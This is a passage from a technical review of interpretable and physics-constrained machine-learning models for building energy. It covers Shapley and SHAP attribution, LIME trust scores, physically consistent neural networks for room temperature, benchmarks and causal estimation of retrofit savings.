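φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have the values of the building being explained and the rest have reference values. The difference f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) is the effect of also switching input i from its reference value to the building's value. The factorials give the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, switch before i.

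With the old building as the reference, there are two inputs and two possible orders.

| Order of the changes | Credit to the lower load | Credit to the higher efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Load first (125 → 75 → 20) | 50 | 55 |
| Efficiency first (125 → 33.3 → 20) | 13.3 | 91.7 |
| Average, the Shapley value | 31.7 | 73.3 |

The two credits add up to 105, the full difference between the buildings, but neither is the saving from a project. Cutting the load saves 50 units with the old heater and 13.3 with the new one, so no owner would save the 31.7 credited to the load. This is true even though the model is correct and the data contain no confounder. An owner who wants to know what insulation would save should change the load in the model and keep the heater the same. This takes one extra run and doesn't require Shapley values.

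The number of groups doubles with each added input, from 4,096 for twelve inputs to more than a billion for thirty, so software avoids evaluating every group. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of groups and works with any model, while Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them quickly. Analysts often rank inputs by the average size of their SHAP values over many buildings.

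### Explanations of operating data

An early application to buildings used LIME to look for predictions that an engineer should doubt. Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Methodology to Explain and Evaluate Data-driven Building Energy Performance Models*, took half-hourly records for 2015 from the chiller plant of a fourteen-storey university building in Hong Kong. They trained five models to predict whether the plant's coefficient of performance (COP) would be high or low, with the boundary at 2.24. For each prediction they fitted a LIME model and kept the ten largest coefficients, which either supported the prediction or conflicted with it. They then combined these into a "trust" score:

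trust = [1 − e^(−(N_s + 1) ÷ (N_c + 1))] × [supporting strength ÷ total strength]

N_s and N_c are the numbers of supporting and conflicting coefficients, and strength is the sum of their sizes. The score is 0.76 when eight supporting coefficients have 80 per cent of the strength, and 0.32 when there is an even split.

| Model | Correct predictions | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 90.5% | 0.408 |
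| Neural network | 92.3% | 0.417 |
| Support vector machine | 93.0% | 0.440 |
| Random forest | 95.4% | 0.374 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 0.365 |

The two most accurate models had the lowest mean trust. Fan and colleagues suggest that the trees may have learned local quirks or contradictory rules that would not carry over to new data. The accuracy test could easily have missed this, because the researchers split the records at random, so many test readings came from within an hour of a training reading. The low scores could also mean a linear approximation fits a collection of trees badly. The researchers did not report whether predictions with low trust were wrong more often, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

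The score was more convincing for picking out individual cases. The random forest's least trusted prediction was a high COP when the cooling load was in its lowest range. The plant usually performed well under heavy load, so an engineer would have good reason to recheck that prediction.

An explanation can also show that an accurate forecast depends little on the equipment an operator controls. Mao and Grammenos (2021), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models for Room Temperature Prediction in Non-domestic Buildings*, predicted temperatures in an Athens office building eight hours ahead with an average error of 0.93 °C. Their explanations showed that past room temperature influenced the predictions most. A model that relies mainly on past temperature is more useful for forecasting than for control, and an operator could not tell this from the average error.

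### Energy benchmarks and the reasons behind them

Benchmarking compares a building's energy use with what a model predicts for similar buildings. Chinde, Chintala and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Model Evaluation and Building Energy Benchmarking for Commercial Buildings*, note that linear regression is often used for this because its structure is simple, but that it lacks accuracy. Arjunan, Poolla and Miller (2019), in *EnergyStar++*, tried to improve the regression behind the ENERGY STAR score while keeping its results explainable. They used data on 1,812 buildings of six types from the national survey that the score relies on, and further data from New York and Seattle.

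On the survey data, gradient-boosted trees raised the adjusted R² by an average of 24.9 per cent and reduced the error by 13.7 per cent compared with the ordinary regression. A regression with added terms for combinations of up to three inputs raised the adjusted R² by 4.9 per cent and reduced the error by 7.0 per cent. The researchers then used SHAP to explain the trees' predictions of energy use intensity for individual offices.

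| | Office open 40 hours a week | Office open 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Opening hours | −0.87 | +7.00 |
| Number of workers | −2.47 | −1.70 |
| Number of computers | −2.62 | +0.74 |
| Floor area | +1.23 | +1.38 |
| Other inputs | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| Prediction for this office | 11.8 | 24.5 |

The SHAP breakdown for the round-the-clock office is useful because it correctly shows that nearly all of the high prediction comes from the opening hours. However, Arjunan and colleagues call the office energy-inefficient because its prediction is above average. Under the ENERGY STAR method, the prediction is a benchmark, not a measure of the building's performance, and a high one means the office is allowed to use more energy. If the office actually used 20, it would be using 18 per cent less than expected for a building that never closes, and would be fairly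 efficient.

The row for computers can be misread in a similar way. Both offices had far fewer computers than the average of 330, yet the count lowered one prediction and raised the other. The paper says that having few computers caused the small office to use more energy, but the SHAP value shows only how the model used the count in combination with its other inputs.

### Energy certificates

Energy certificates provide far more records than most building datasets. They also make physical errors easier to recognise, because the energy figure on a certificate often comes from a heat-balance calculation whose behaviour engineers know. In *An interpretable data analytics-based energy benchmarking process for supporting retrofit decisions*, Piscitelli, Razzano and colleagues (2025) trained five models on 48,917 certificates for homes in Piedmont, Italy. The best was a Bayesian ensemble of decision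 trees, with an R² of 0.81.

They checked it with accumulated local effects, a method related to partial dependence that changes an input slightly for buildings already near each value and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction. Predicted energy use should rise with the ratio of a home's exposed surface to its volume, because a higher ratio means more surface to lose heat through. Instead, the curve went up and down, with abrupt jumps where there were few homes, a problem that was not visible in the R².

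Piscitelli and colleagues responded by narrowing the permitted range of three of the twelve inputs, which removed about 14 per cent of the records, and retraining the model. The curve then rose throughout, and the root mean square error fell from 44.5 to 39.9 kWh/m² a year. Some of that improvement may come from dropping unusual homes that were hard to predict. The model also no longer covers those homes, so an official could not use it for a flat in a much warmer or colder place.

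They then predicted the effect of retrofits on a 36 m² flat from 1960, whose energy demand the model put at 311 kWh/m².

| Retrofit | Predicted demand (kWh/m² a year) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|
| New boiler | 255 | 56 |
| Insulation and new windows | 75 | 237 |
| All three | 51 | 260 |

The model had learned the same interaction that arises when load is divided by efficiency. It predicts that the new boiler saves 56 kWh/m² in the flat as it stands, but only 23 kWh/m² once the flat has insulation and new windows. To explain these predictions, the researchers used a break-down plot, which calculates the inputs' contributions in a single order instead of averaging over all possible orders. They put the inputs that the retrofit doesn't change first, so those contributions are identical before and after, and any difference comes from the retrofit. This suits an owner better than a Shapley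 value because the order matches the decision.

Other studies draw retrofit advice directly from SHAP values. In *Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Energy Performance Assessment in Residential Buildings*, Seraj, Abbaspour and Bahadori-Jahromi (2026) used simulations because they considered the British certificate records too inconsistent. Their model reached an R² of 0.98 on more than 8,000 simulated British homes. Air leakage, thermostat setting and type of heating had the largest SHAP values, up to 50 or 60 kWh/m² in some homes, while U-values mostly contributed 10 to 20 kWh/m². Seraj and colleagues conclude that sealing leaks may often save as much energy as insulation or more, and contrast this with a British retrofit programme that has mainly paid for insulation.

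The conclusion may be right, but the SHAP values are weak evidence for it. An input that varies widely in the sample tends to get large SHAP values, whether or not an owner can change it by that much. For one London maisonette in the study, SHAP credited the 18 °C thermostat setting with more than 45 kWh/m², even though a thermostat setting is not something a builder can install. In the example house from earlier sections, lowering the air change rate from 0.7 to 0.5 would cut the heat loss by 16.5 W/K, whereas insulating the walls would cut it by 30 W/K. The researchers could have tested their advice by sealing the leaks in the same homes in their simulator and running it again.

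SHAP has also helped to sort homes into groups. *An explainable AI framework for prioritising EPC D-G retrofits* (2026) describes a model of carbon emissions based on 9.7 million certificate records from England and Wales, with an R² of 0.82. Grouping the homes using SHAP values produced four types. The two high-priority types were large, exposed homes without insulation and partly insulated homes with gas boilers that could switch to another form of heating. Two homes with the same emissions may need different work, and an accuracy score or a list of predicted emissions would not separate them.

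In *Explainable AI for building energy retrofitting under data scarcity* (2025), Rempi, Pelekis and colleagues used SHAP partly to choose the inputs for a network that recommends retrofit measures in Latvia. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed discuss possible retrofits without explicitly recommending any.

### Correlated inputs and impossible buildings

Correlated inputs can distort a regression's coefficients, and they also make it uncertain how much each input contributed to a forecast. If a gas model uses temperatures from two nearby weather stations, one training run may assign the whole slope of 5.3 kWh per degree to the first station, and another run may assign it to the second. On a day 10 °C colder than average, SHAP attributes 53 kWh to the first station in one model and nothing to it in the other, although the forecasts are the same.

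Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1 per cent, but it meant reporting ties between inputs that the data cannot separate. A tie is the right answer for the weather stations, since an engineer only needs to know that outdoor temperature matters.

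Explanations can also depend on buildings that could not exist. The 1960 flat in Piedmont has 112 m² of exposed surface and a surface-to-volume ratio of 0.76. Permutation importance, which the study also used, shuffles one input among the homes and measures how much the error grows. If the flat were given another home's ratio of 0.2 while its other inputs stayed the same, its volume would be 560 m³ on a floor of 36 m², which implies ceilings more than 15 metres high. The model was not trained on any such flat, so its prediction for one means very little. Partial dependence and the common form of SHAP mix inputs in the same way. Accumulated local effects largely avoid the problem because they change an input only by small amounts.

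SHAP can instead fill in the missing inputs from buildings that resemble the one in question. This produces more realistic combinations, but it can assign importance to an input that the model ignores because that input is correlated with one it uses. Caraker and colleagues also show that their result still holds for this version when the correlated inputs have equal effects.

### Unstable and conflicting explanations

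SHAP values depend on the reference building as well as the building being explained. If the reference building in the load example had an efficiency of 2 instead of 0.8, it would use 50 units. SHAP would then credit 16.7 units to the renovated building's lower load and 13.3 to its higher efficiency. Load would replace efficiency as the main reason, even though the model and the renovated building had not changed.

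Software often draws its reference buildings at random, so the explanation can change from one run to the next. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, tested ten models on five energy datasets and reduced this variability by about 38 per cent on average by choosing background records that resembled the unusual reading. An operator who sees a strange peak on a cold Monday probably wants a comparison with other cold Mondays. However, a repeatable explanation can still be wrong, because even a badly chosen reference gives the same answer every time if it is fixed.

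Scores for explanation quality need the same care. Nanduri and colleagues tested one neural network on 2,503 building records and another on power-line faults. The SHAP explanations of the fault network scored 1.00 for fidelity and 0.998 for stability. In the abstract, they describe the framework as a whole as nearly perfect on both measures, but in the body of the paper they report that the building network's SHAP values are highly sensitive to small changes and that LIME does not work well for that network.

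Fidelity here measures whether the SHAP values add up to the model's prediction. In the load example, credits of 50 and 55 add up to 105, and so do 13.3 and 91.7, so both divisions would score perfectly even if one were more useful. The framework also passes the results to a language model, which rewrites them as five short points for non-specialists. Clearer wording would not make an unstable explanation more reliable and might hide the instability.

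Different methods can disagree about the same model. *ShapG* (2024) reports that, for a neural network trained on housing data, several versions of SHAP ranked the same two inputs first and second, while LIME reversed their order. The disagreement is often small. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), importance rankings from a method that splits a model into separate effects had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with SHAP rankings. The lowest correlation was 0.76, on a bike-sharing dataset. These figures are for rankings over whole datasets, and explanations of single predictions may agree less. Neither comparison used building energy data. An engineer who gets the same leading inputs from two methods is less likely to be misled by a flaw in one of them, but both methods would reproduce an error in the model itself.

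### Explaining the model or replacing it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least when the inputs have a clear meaning, as they do in most building data. If many different models fit the data equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is interpretable.

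The part about faithfulness applies most directly to LIME, whose linear model is an approximation. A partial dependence curve or an exactly calculated SHAP value correctly summarizes the model. The credits of 31.7 and 73.3 are correct, but people easily mistake them for savings. An interpretable model would avoid that mistake here, because an engineer who can see "load divided by efficiency" does not need to divide up the credit.

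The evidence from buildings is mixed on whether readable models predict as accurately as opaque ones. The linear regression for the Swiss flat, whose designers had prepared the inputs carefully, predicted better than a neural network. In Piedmont, a single decision tree had an R² of only 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the collection of trees. The researchers did not try an additive model, which might have closed much of this large gap. Rudin's advice is therefore easiest to follow where someone has the time and knowledge to build a good readable model, and where the consequences of a wrong answer are serious enough to justify the work.

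Defenders of post-hoc explanations can reply that an explanation does not have to show causes to be useful for finding errors. In the Piedmont study, the irregular curve led the researchers to a fault in a model that had passed its accuracy test. The SHAP result for ComStock, in which efficient chillers raised predicted energy use, was a similar warning. In both cases, someone had to know which way the curve should go to recognize the problem. An engineer without that knowledge could have read the ComStock result as advice to buy a less efficient chiller.

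## Neural networks with building physics in their structure

Some researchers give a neural network a structure that rules out certain errors, so they don't have to rely on an engineer to notice a curve that slopes the wrong way.

Much of the case for putting building physics into a neural network's structure comes from a failure that Loris Di Natale and colleagues, at the Swiss research institute Empa and the university EPFL, reported in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from each reading in a series to the next, to predict the temperature of a bedroom. The LSTM had a lower training error than the two models they compared it with. But when they changed the heating and cooling inputs, it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating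 on.

### Why years of records did not prevent the failure

The bedroom is in a flat in an experimental building in Dübendorf, the town where Bünning and colleagues tested their linear model. Di Natale's team had more than three years of data, but normal operation leaves the same gaps every year, with hardly any heating in July or cooling in January. Validating on held-back data does not reveal the problem, because those data have the same gaps.

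A network can predict such data accurately without learning what heating does. Suppose a thermostat keeps the example house at 20 °C all winter. A network that always predicts 20 °C, whatever the heating input, will be almost exactly right. It will still predict 20 °C if an engineer simulates a 5 °C day with the heating off. A controller that relied on this network would switch the heating off, because the network predicts no loss of comfort.

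Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, suspect that something similar happened in the Swiss flat. Windows cover its whole east side, so its temperature depends heavily on the sun and the weather. Several controllers had run the flat over the years, but all aimed for a comfortable temperature and reacted to the weather in much the same way. The network could therefore predict the temperature from the weather and the time alone. In effect, it had learned how the flat behaves under its usual controls, which is enough to forecast its temperature but not to choose different controls.

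### Physical consistency as a set of signs

To rule out this failure, the researchers first had to define it. They use partial derivatives, which measure how much an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Write P(j) for the heating power at step j, with cooling counted as negative, and T(k) for the predicted temperature at a later step k. A model is physically consistent with respect to power if

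∂T(k)/∂P(j) > 0 for every step j before k

An extra burst of heat must therefore raise all later temperatures, and extra cooling must lower them. A higher outdoor temperature, a warmer neighbouring room or more sunshine must also raise them. A model can meet this condition for some of these inputs and not for others.

The definition covers only the direction of an effect, so a model in which a kilowatt of heating warms a room by a thousandth of a degree would satisfy it.

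### The resistance-capacitance equation

Many grey-box models already have the right signs. A resistance-capacitance (RC) model treats a room like an electrical circuit, in which the walls resist the flow of heat and the structure stores it. The simplest version is the heat balance of the example house, calculated in short steps:

T(k+1) = T(k) + a × P(k) − b × [T(k) − T_out(k)] − c × [T(k) − T_adj(k)] + e × S(k)

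T_adj is the temperature of the neighbouring room and S is the sunshine on the windows. The constant a is the length of a time step divided by C, the heat the structure absorbs per degree, and b is a × H, where H is the heat loss coefficient. The constant c is the equivalent of b for the wall between the two rooms, and e scales S.

Suppose the example house absorbs 10 kWh for each degree it warms, and each step is 15 minutes long. One kilowatt of heating delivers 0.25 kWh in a step, so a is 0.025 °C per kW. With a heat loss coefficient of 200 W/K, b is 0.005. At 20 °C inside and 5 °C outside, the house loses 0.005 × 15 = 0.075 °C per step. The 2.4 kW from the heating and 0.6 kW from the sun and occupants add 3 × 0.025 = 0.075 °C, so the temperature stays level. With the heating off for 24 hours, the calculated temperature falls to about 15 °C.

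The equation has few parameters and an engineer can interpret all of them, but the heat a building gains from the sun is hard to calculate. A weather station usually measures sunshine on a horizontal surface, so the modeller has to work out how much comes through each window as the sun moves. Trees or neighbouring buildings make this harder. The effect of occupants is even harder to put into a formula.

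### A network with a physical part

The physically consistent neural network keeps the RC equation for heating and heat loss, and leaves the rest to a neural network. It calculates the temperature as the sum of a learned part D and an "energy accumulator" E:

T(k) = D(k) + E(k)

D(k+1) = D(k) + f(D(k), x(k))

E(k+1) = E(k) + a × P(k) − b × [T(k) − T_out(k)] − c × [T(k) − T_adj(k)]

At the start of a forecast, D equals the measured temperature and E is zero. The function f is a neural network, in this case built around an LSTM. Its inputs x are sunshine, time of day, day of the week and month. For cooling, a separate constant d replaces a. Training fits a, b, c, d and the network's weights together. The modeller needs to know which rooms are adjacent, but nothing about the walls.

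The guarantee depends on what f does not receive. Suppose an engineer runs the model twice with the same weather, and uses more heating in the second run. The learned part D is identical in both runs, because neither the heating nor the room temperature is among its inputs. It therefore cancels out of the difference Δ between the two predictions, which follows a short equation:

Δ(k+1) = (1 − b − c) × Δ(k) + a × (extra power at step k)

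The difference starts at zero, and the extra power makes it positive if a is positive. If 1 − b − c is also positive, the difference stays positive, although it shrinks as the warmer room loses more heat. In the example house, where c is zero, an extra kilowatt for one quarter of an hour makes the room 0.025 °C warmer at the next step and still 0.016 °C warmer a day later. If b were 1.2 instead of 0.005, which would mean faster heat loss than in any real room, 1 − b − c would be −0.2, and the extra heat would lower the temperature two steps later.

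The same argument applies to the outdoor temperature, with b in place of a, and to the neighbouring room's temperature, with c. The effects of power, outdoor temperature and neighbouring temperature therefore have the right signs if a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. This holds for any weather and any heating pattern, including patterns absent from the training data. In the 2021 experiments, the constants stayed in the permitted range without any restriction. The 2022 version keeps them positive by adjusting their logarithms.

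The model has no such guarantee for sunshine, which is handled by f, so it could predict a cooler room on a brighter day. The researchers left sunshine in f because its effect through the windows is complicated. They also argue that a controller doesn't need the guarantee, since a given amount of sun adds the same heat whichever heating schedule the controller chooses, but this argument fails if the controller also operates the blinds.

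### Accuracy in the Swiss flat

Di Natale's team compared their network with an RC model on almost 2,000 three-day sequences from the validation data.

| Hours ahead | RC model, average error (°C) | Physically consistent network, average error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 48 | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| 72 | 1.48 | 0.88 |

The RC model was more accurate for the first hour. The network sets its internal memory by predicting the three hours before the forecast, so it may start from a temperature slightly different from the measured one. After three days, the network's error was 40 per cent lower than the RC model's.

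Some of that advantage may come from how the researchers set up the comparison rather than from the neural network itself. They fitted the RC model to predict one step ahead, so its errors build up over a long forecast, whereas they trained the network to minimise its error over the whole three days. They also picked the best of several networks using the same validation data on which they report these errors. They acknowledge that a better physical model might have outperformed their simple one.

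The comparison with ordinary LSTMs used several training runs for each kind of network. The errors below are mean squared errors on rescaled data, multiplied by 1,000.

| | Average training error | Average validation error | Range of validation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five runs | 0.85 | 2.10 | 1.77 to 2.30 |
| Physically consistent network, six runs | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.65 to 1.97 |

The LSTMs fitted the training data much more closely but did worse on the validation data, a sign that they had memorised details that did not recur. The physical structure seems to have limited this in the other networks. The best LSTM was still more accurate than the worst physically consistent network, so the safer conclusion is that, in this flat, the guarantee of physical consistency did not reduce accuracy on new data.

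### Penalties for unphysical predictions

Modellers can also leave the network's structure alone and penalise unphysical behaviour during training. The training procedure then minimises

prediction error + λ × (total size of the wrong-signed derivatives)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Di Natale and colleagues tested this approach with λ at 100, alongside other models of the three main rooms of the flat. They measured the errors over more than 750 three-day sequences.

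| Model | Signs guaranteed | Average error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear grey-box model | Yes | 1.79 |
| The same, with a network fitted afterwards to its errors | Yes | 1.50 |
| Regression on current weather and power, with a filter for noise | No | 1.35 |
| LSTM | No | 1.27 |
| LSTM with a penalty | No | 1.37 |
| Physically consistent networks, three versions | Yes | 1.17 to 1.25 |

The penalty made the LSTM slightly less accurate and its derivatives smaller, but did not correct their signs. The researchers calculated more than two million derivatives for each of these models and found wrong signs as often with the penalty as without it. A derivative of −0.001 is penalised a hundredth as much as one of −0.1, and a derivative of zero is not penalised at all, so training can reduce the penalty by making the forecast almost insensitive to heating. Both LSTMs gave nearly the same forecast whether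 the flat was heated, cooled or left alone.

This trial of penalties was limited because the researchers penalised only the derivatives of the final temperature in each sequence, to save computing time, and did not try other values of λ. Better tuning might have helped, but no value of λ would guarantee the signs of the derivatives in conditions the training data do not cover.

The regression with an error of 1.35 °C gave the heating in one room a negative coefficient, but an engineer could at least spot that mistake by reading the model. The linear grey-box model had the right signs by design, but its fitted heating effect was close to zero, so it would have been about as useless to a controller as the LSTM.

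The two approaches can also be combined. In *Physics-constrained Deep Learning of Multi-zone Building Thermal Dynamics*, Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2020) modelled a real office building with 20 zones, which are rooms or groups of rooms with their own temperature. They structured the network like a conventional physical model and penalised predictions outside realistic limits. They also restricted some of the weights so that stored heat must dissipate over time. They report that a model trained on 10 days of measurements could predict the next 20. Their restrictions prevent forecast temperatures from growing without limit, but do not guarantee that the model predicts a warmer room when heating increases.

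### A change of schedule in six classrooms

A building whose operation changes gives a fairer test, because the new readings show what happened. In *Dealing with Corner Cases in Occupant-Centric Control*, Zhan, Botterud and colleagues (2025) used such a change to test four models in six adjoining university classrooms. In the first winter, the heating followed a fixed timetable. In the second, it followed the class schedule and let the rooms stay cooler before the first class of the day and after the last. The researchers trained the models on two months of data from the first winter and used them to predict temperatures 24 hours ahead.

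| Model | Error under the old timetable (°C) | Error under the new schedule (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| LSTM with a penalty | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Physically consistent network | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| RC model | 1.39 | 1.78 |

The three networks were similarly accurate under the old timetable, but their predictions differed under the new schedule. On one evening, both LSTMs predicted that a room would warm up just after its radiator switched off, as if the radiator had been cooling it. They also predicted that one classroom would start to warm at 7 am, two hours before its own heating came on, because the heating had started in two other rooms. Under the old timetable, all the rooms had warmed up together. When the researchers switched off the other two radiators in the model's inputs, the false rise disappeared.

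On one day in the first winter, more than 90 people were in a room that normally holds fewer than 50. No model predicted the resulting heat a day ahead. Three hours ahead, only the physically consistent network predicted that the temperature would rise, while both LSTMs and the RC model predicted a fall. A controller using any of those three would have started cooling too late. Because this was a single day, it gives little idea of how often such errors occur.

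These results, from a different research group and a real building, support putting physics in the network's structure rather than in a penalty. However, Zhan and colleagues used a single network whose weights could not be negative, rather than the two-part Swiss network. The RC model's high error shows that sound physics does not guarantee an accurate forecast, although the model was simple and the researchers had fitted it to short stretches of data. It had still been effective in earlier control experiments in the same classrooms. The researchers did not compare the four models as controllers, so it is still unknown whether the physically consistent network would save energy or improve comfort.

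### A benchmark that favours black-box models

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Physics vs. Structure* (Vasisht, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on a detailed simulation of a commercial building with several zones: linear models, ordinary neural networks, two kinds of neural network designed for systems that change over time, and physically consistent neural networks. The study also varied the training data and whether each zone had its own model or shared one with its neighbours. In most tests, nonlinear black-box models of separate zones were more accurate than physics-constrained models of connected zones, and more robust outside the conditions of the training data.

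The result is harder to dismiss because three of the researchers, Tuor, Drgoňa and Vrabie, had earlier argued for physical constraints using the 20-zone office. It contradicts the claims, which the Swiss and classroom studies seem to support, that physical structure improves accuracy and helps a model perform well under new conditions. At the least, neither benefit occurs in every case.

The benchmark's relevance to the LSTM failure depends on what it measured. Its abstract lists accuracy over short and long periods, computing requirements and ease of development. It mentions a trade-off with physical consistency, but no test in which the researchers changed the heating or cooling and checked which way the predictions moved. A model can do best on all the listed measures and still respond to heating or cooling in the wrong direction, as the Swiss LSTM shows. The robustness result could be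 more relevant if the unfamiliar conditions included unusual heating and cooling, because the black-box models must then have handled these well. If the conditions were mainly unusual weather, the result is little evidence of how the models would perform in control.

The headline comparison also changes two things at once, because the winning models were black-box and each covered a single zone. Separate models may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to physics. Among the three physically consistent networks in the Swiss flat, the one that modelled each room separately had the lowest error, at 1.17 °C against 1.22 and 1.25 °C for the others.

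The type of building may also matter. Many commercial buildings heat and cool with air, so the heat a room receives depends on the airflow multiplied by a temperature difference. The physical part of a consistent network needs this heat as an input, so someone has to calculate it or train another function to estimate it. In the Swiss flat, the researchers could divide the metered heat among the rooms according to how long each valve was open.

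The benchmark is a good reason to choose the simpler black-box model for someone who only needs a temperature forecast for a building like the simulated one. But a small gain in accuracy is useless to someone designing a controller if the model predicts that cooling warms the room.

### General models for homes

All of these networks are trained on data from the building they will later model. Several groups are trying to train one thermal model that works in homes outside its training data. An early example, *GenTL* (Raisch and Goebel, 2025), pre-trained a network on 450 single-family houses in Central Europe. After further training on data from each of 144 new houses, the network's errors were 42 per cent lower on average than those of models pre-trained on a single house.

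Dai, Nweye and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a foundational thermal model for residential buildings*, go further and use no training data from the new home. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 32 simulated homes in Texas, California and Vermont and tested it on 247. Its typical error (RMSE) one step ahead was 0.30 °C in Texas, 0.48 °C in California and 0.29 °C in Vermont. A general-purpose forecasting model had errors of 2 to 3 °C before retraining on the homes and 0.35 to 0.50 °C afterwards.

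Dai and colleagues credit their model's accuracy to two physics-based features of its design. The network predicts the change in temperature instead of the temperature itself, and it receives the rate at which each input is changing. Neither feature restricts the sign of any effect, so this model has no guarantee like the Swiss one. The evidence that the physics helps is also weak. The LSTM used for comparison had the same overall design apart from one type of layer, yet its errors were 58 to 97 per cent higher, so the layers may explain more of the gain than the physics does. The reported errors may also be unreliable, because the formula for the rate of change at a given moment uses the readings before and after it. For the latest reading, the one after it is the temperature the model has to predict. The paper does not explain how the researchers dealt with this, and if that temperature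 entered the inputs, the reported errors are too low.

Variety in the training data may matter more than either feature. Dai and colleagues trained on homes with no heating or cooling, with randomly altered amounts, and with more normal operation. Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such variety directly in *Very Exciting*. They trained neural networks with no physics in their structure on 64 simulated houses and used them to control the heating in 32 others.

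Networks trained on normal operation had average errors of 0.03 to 0.08 °C on normal data, but 1.1 to 3.6 °C once they controlled the heating. Networks trained on deliberately varied heating had errors of 0.14 to 0.34 °C on normal data and about the same under control. The best of these controlled the houses better than a linear model refitted daily to each house's latest 12 days of data. Its combined score for discomfort and heating, where lower is better, was 6.4 per cent lower on average.

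This is a real alternative to physical structure, because a simulated house can be heated at random without disturbing occupants. But it offers no guarantee. The houses used for training and testing came from the same simulator, and a real house may differ from all of them in ways that matter. The controllers also had perfect weather forecasts.

A plain RC equation can also work in unfamiliar buildings if its coefficients are updated during operation. In *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (Shieh and Fu, 2026), each room of a simulated office has an equation with six coefficients. The controller estimates their starting values from the floor plan and corrects them every five minutes. On three sets of new buildings, its combined score for discomfort, energy and carbon was 84 to 91 per cent lower than that of a basic conventional controller. Its advantage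 over well-tuned conventional rules was much smaller, and fell to 1.4 per cent on the hardest set of buildings when both controllers had to protect empty rooms from frost. The results show that a controller for a new building may need neither a large neural network nor months of data. However, Shieh and Fu did not test a neural network, so it is unclear which approach is better.

### What correct signs leave unexplained

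A physically consistent network is still mostly a black box. Its physical part has four constants for heating, cooling and heat loss. The learned part of the Swiss network has more than three million weights, judging by the sizes of its layers. If the forecast for a sunny afternoon is two degrees too high, an engineer cannot tell from the constants whether the network overestimated the heat from the sun or included heat from a visitor who did not come.

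Even the constants are less informative than they seem. In principle, an engineer could divide b by a to get the heat loss coefficient, which for the example house is 0.005 ÷ 0.025 = 0.2 kW/K, or 200 W/K. But the Swiss researchers started the training from rules of thumb, such as a fall of 1.5 °C in six hours when it is 25 °C colder outside, and the constants hardly changed. The heating constant went from 2 to 2.01 and the one for outdoor heat loss stayed at 1.50, in units of degrees gained or lost over a few hours. The rules of thumb may have been very good, or the data may have had little influence on the constants, so a heat loss coefficient calculated from this network might only reflect the original guess.

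For control, the size of the heating effect matters as much as its sign. If the model's value of a is half the true value, a controller set to warm a room by one degree will supply enough heat for two. The mathematical guarantee does not rule out this error, and the model may still forecast well under normal operation.

The network also has no input for insulation, so an engineer might try to represent a retrofit by lowering b. If new wall insulation cuts the heat loss of the example house from 200 to 170 W/K, b should fall from 0.005 to 0.00425. But the learned part takes the month as an input, so it may already account for some of the heat loss typical of January. That share would stay in the forecast after the engineer changed b, and the model would underestimate the insulation's effect. The only retrofit Di Natale's team suggest modelling is replacing the heating or cooling system, which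 changes the power supplied, so the guarantee still applies.

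## Estimating what a retrofit or control change causes

A neural network with physical constraints that guarantee the right sign for each effect can still overestimate or underestimate how much a retrofit will save. Causal inference, a branch of statistics, uses records of buildings with and without a retrofit or control change to estimate its effect. A randomised experiment would be simpler, but Graham (2022) notes in *Causal inference for data centric engineering* that engineers often have to study interventions that were not randomly assigned.

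### Adjusting the chiller figures

An analyst begins with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first would change the second. The chiller example needs three arrows:

cooling demand → type of chiller

cooling demand → electricity use

type of chiller → electricity use

The owner wants to know the effect represented by the last arrow. The other two connect the chiller to the electricity bill by a second route, called a back-door path, which makes efficient chillers look wasteful. To close this path, the analyst compares the two chillers separately among busy and quiet buildings, then averages the results using each group's share of the whole city:

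average use if all buildings had chiller x = Σ (average use with chiller x at demand d) × (share of all buildings with demand d)

Half the buildings are busy, so average use would be 20.8 kWh/m² with efficient chillers (0.5 × 33.3 + 0.5 × 8.3) and 41.7 kWh/m² with inefficient ones (0.5 × 66.7 + 0.5 × 16.7), which matches the true halving.

Adjusting for confounders works only if the analyst has measured every important one, and the analyst cannot confirm this from the data. If well-managed buildings tend to have efficient chillers and nobody recorded the quality of management, the adjusted estimate of the chillers' savings will include savings that come from good management.

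Comparable buildings must also exist with and without the measure. Analysts can check this by estimating each building's probability of having the measure and seeing whether the estimates for the two groups overlap.

Finally, one building's retrofit must not affect another's energy use, and the measure must mean the same thing throughout the data. Zalipski and colleagues expect this to hold for most retrofits. Flats may be an exception, because a flat loses less heat when the one next door is warmer.

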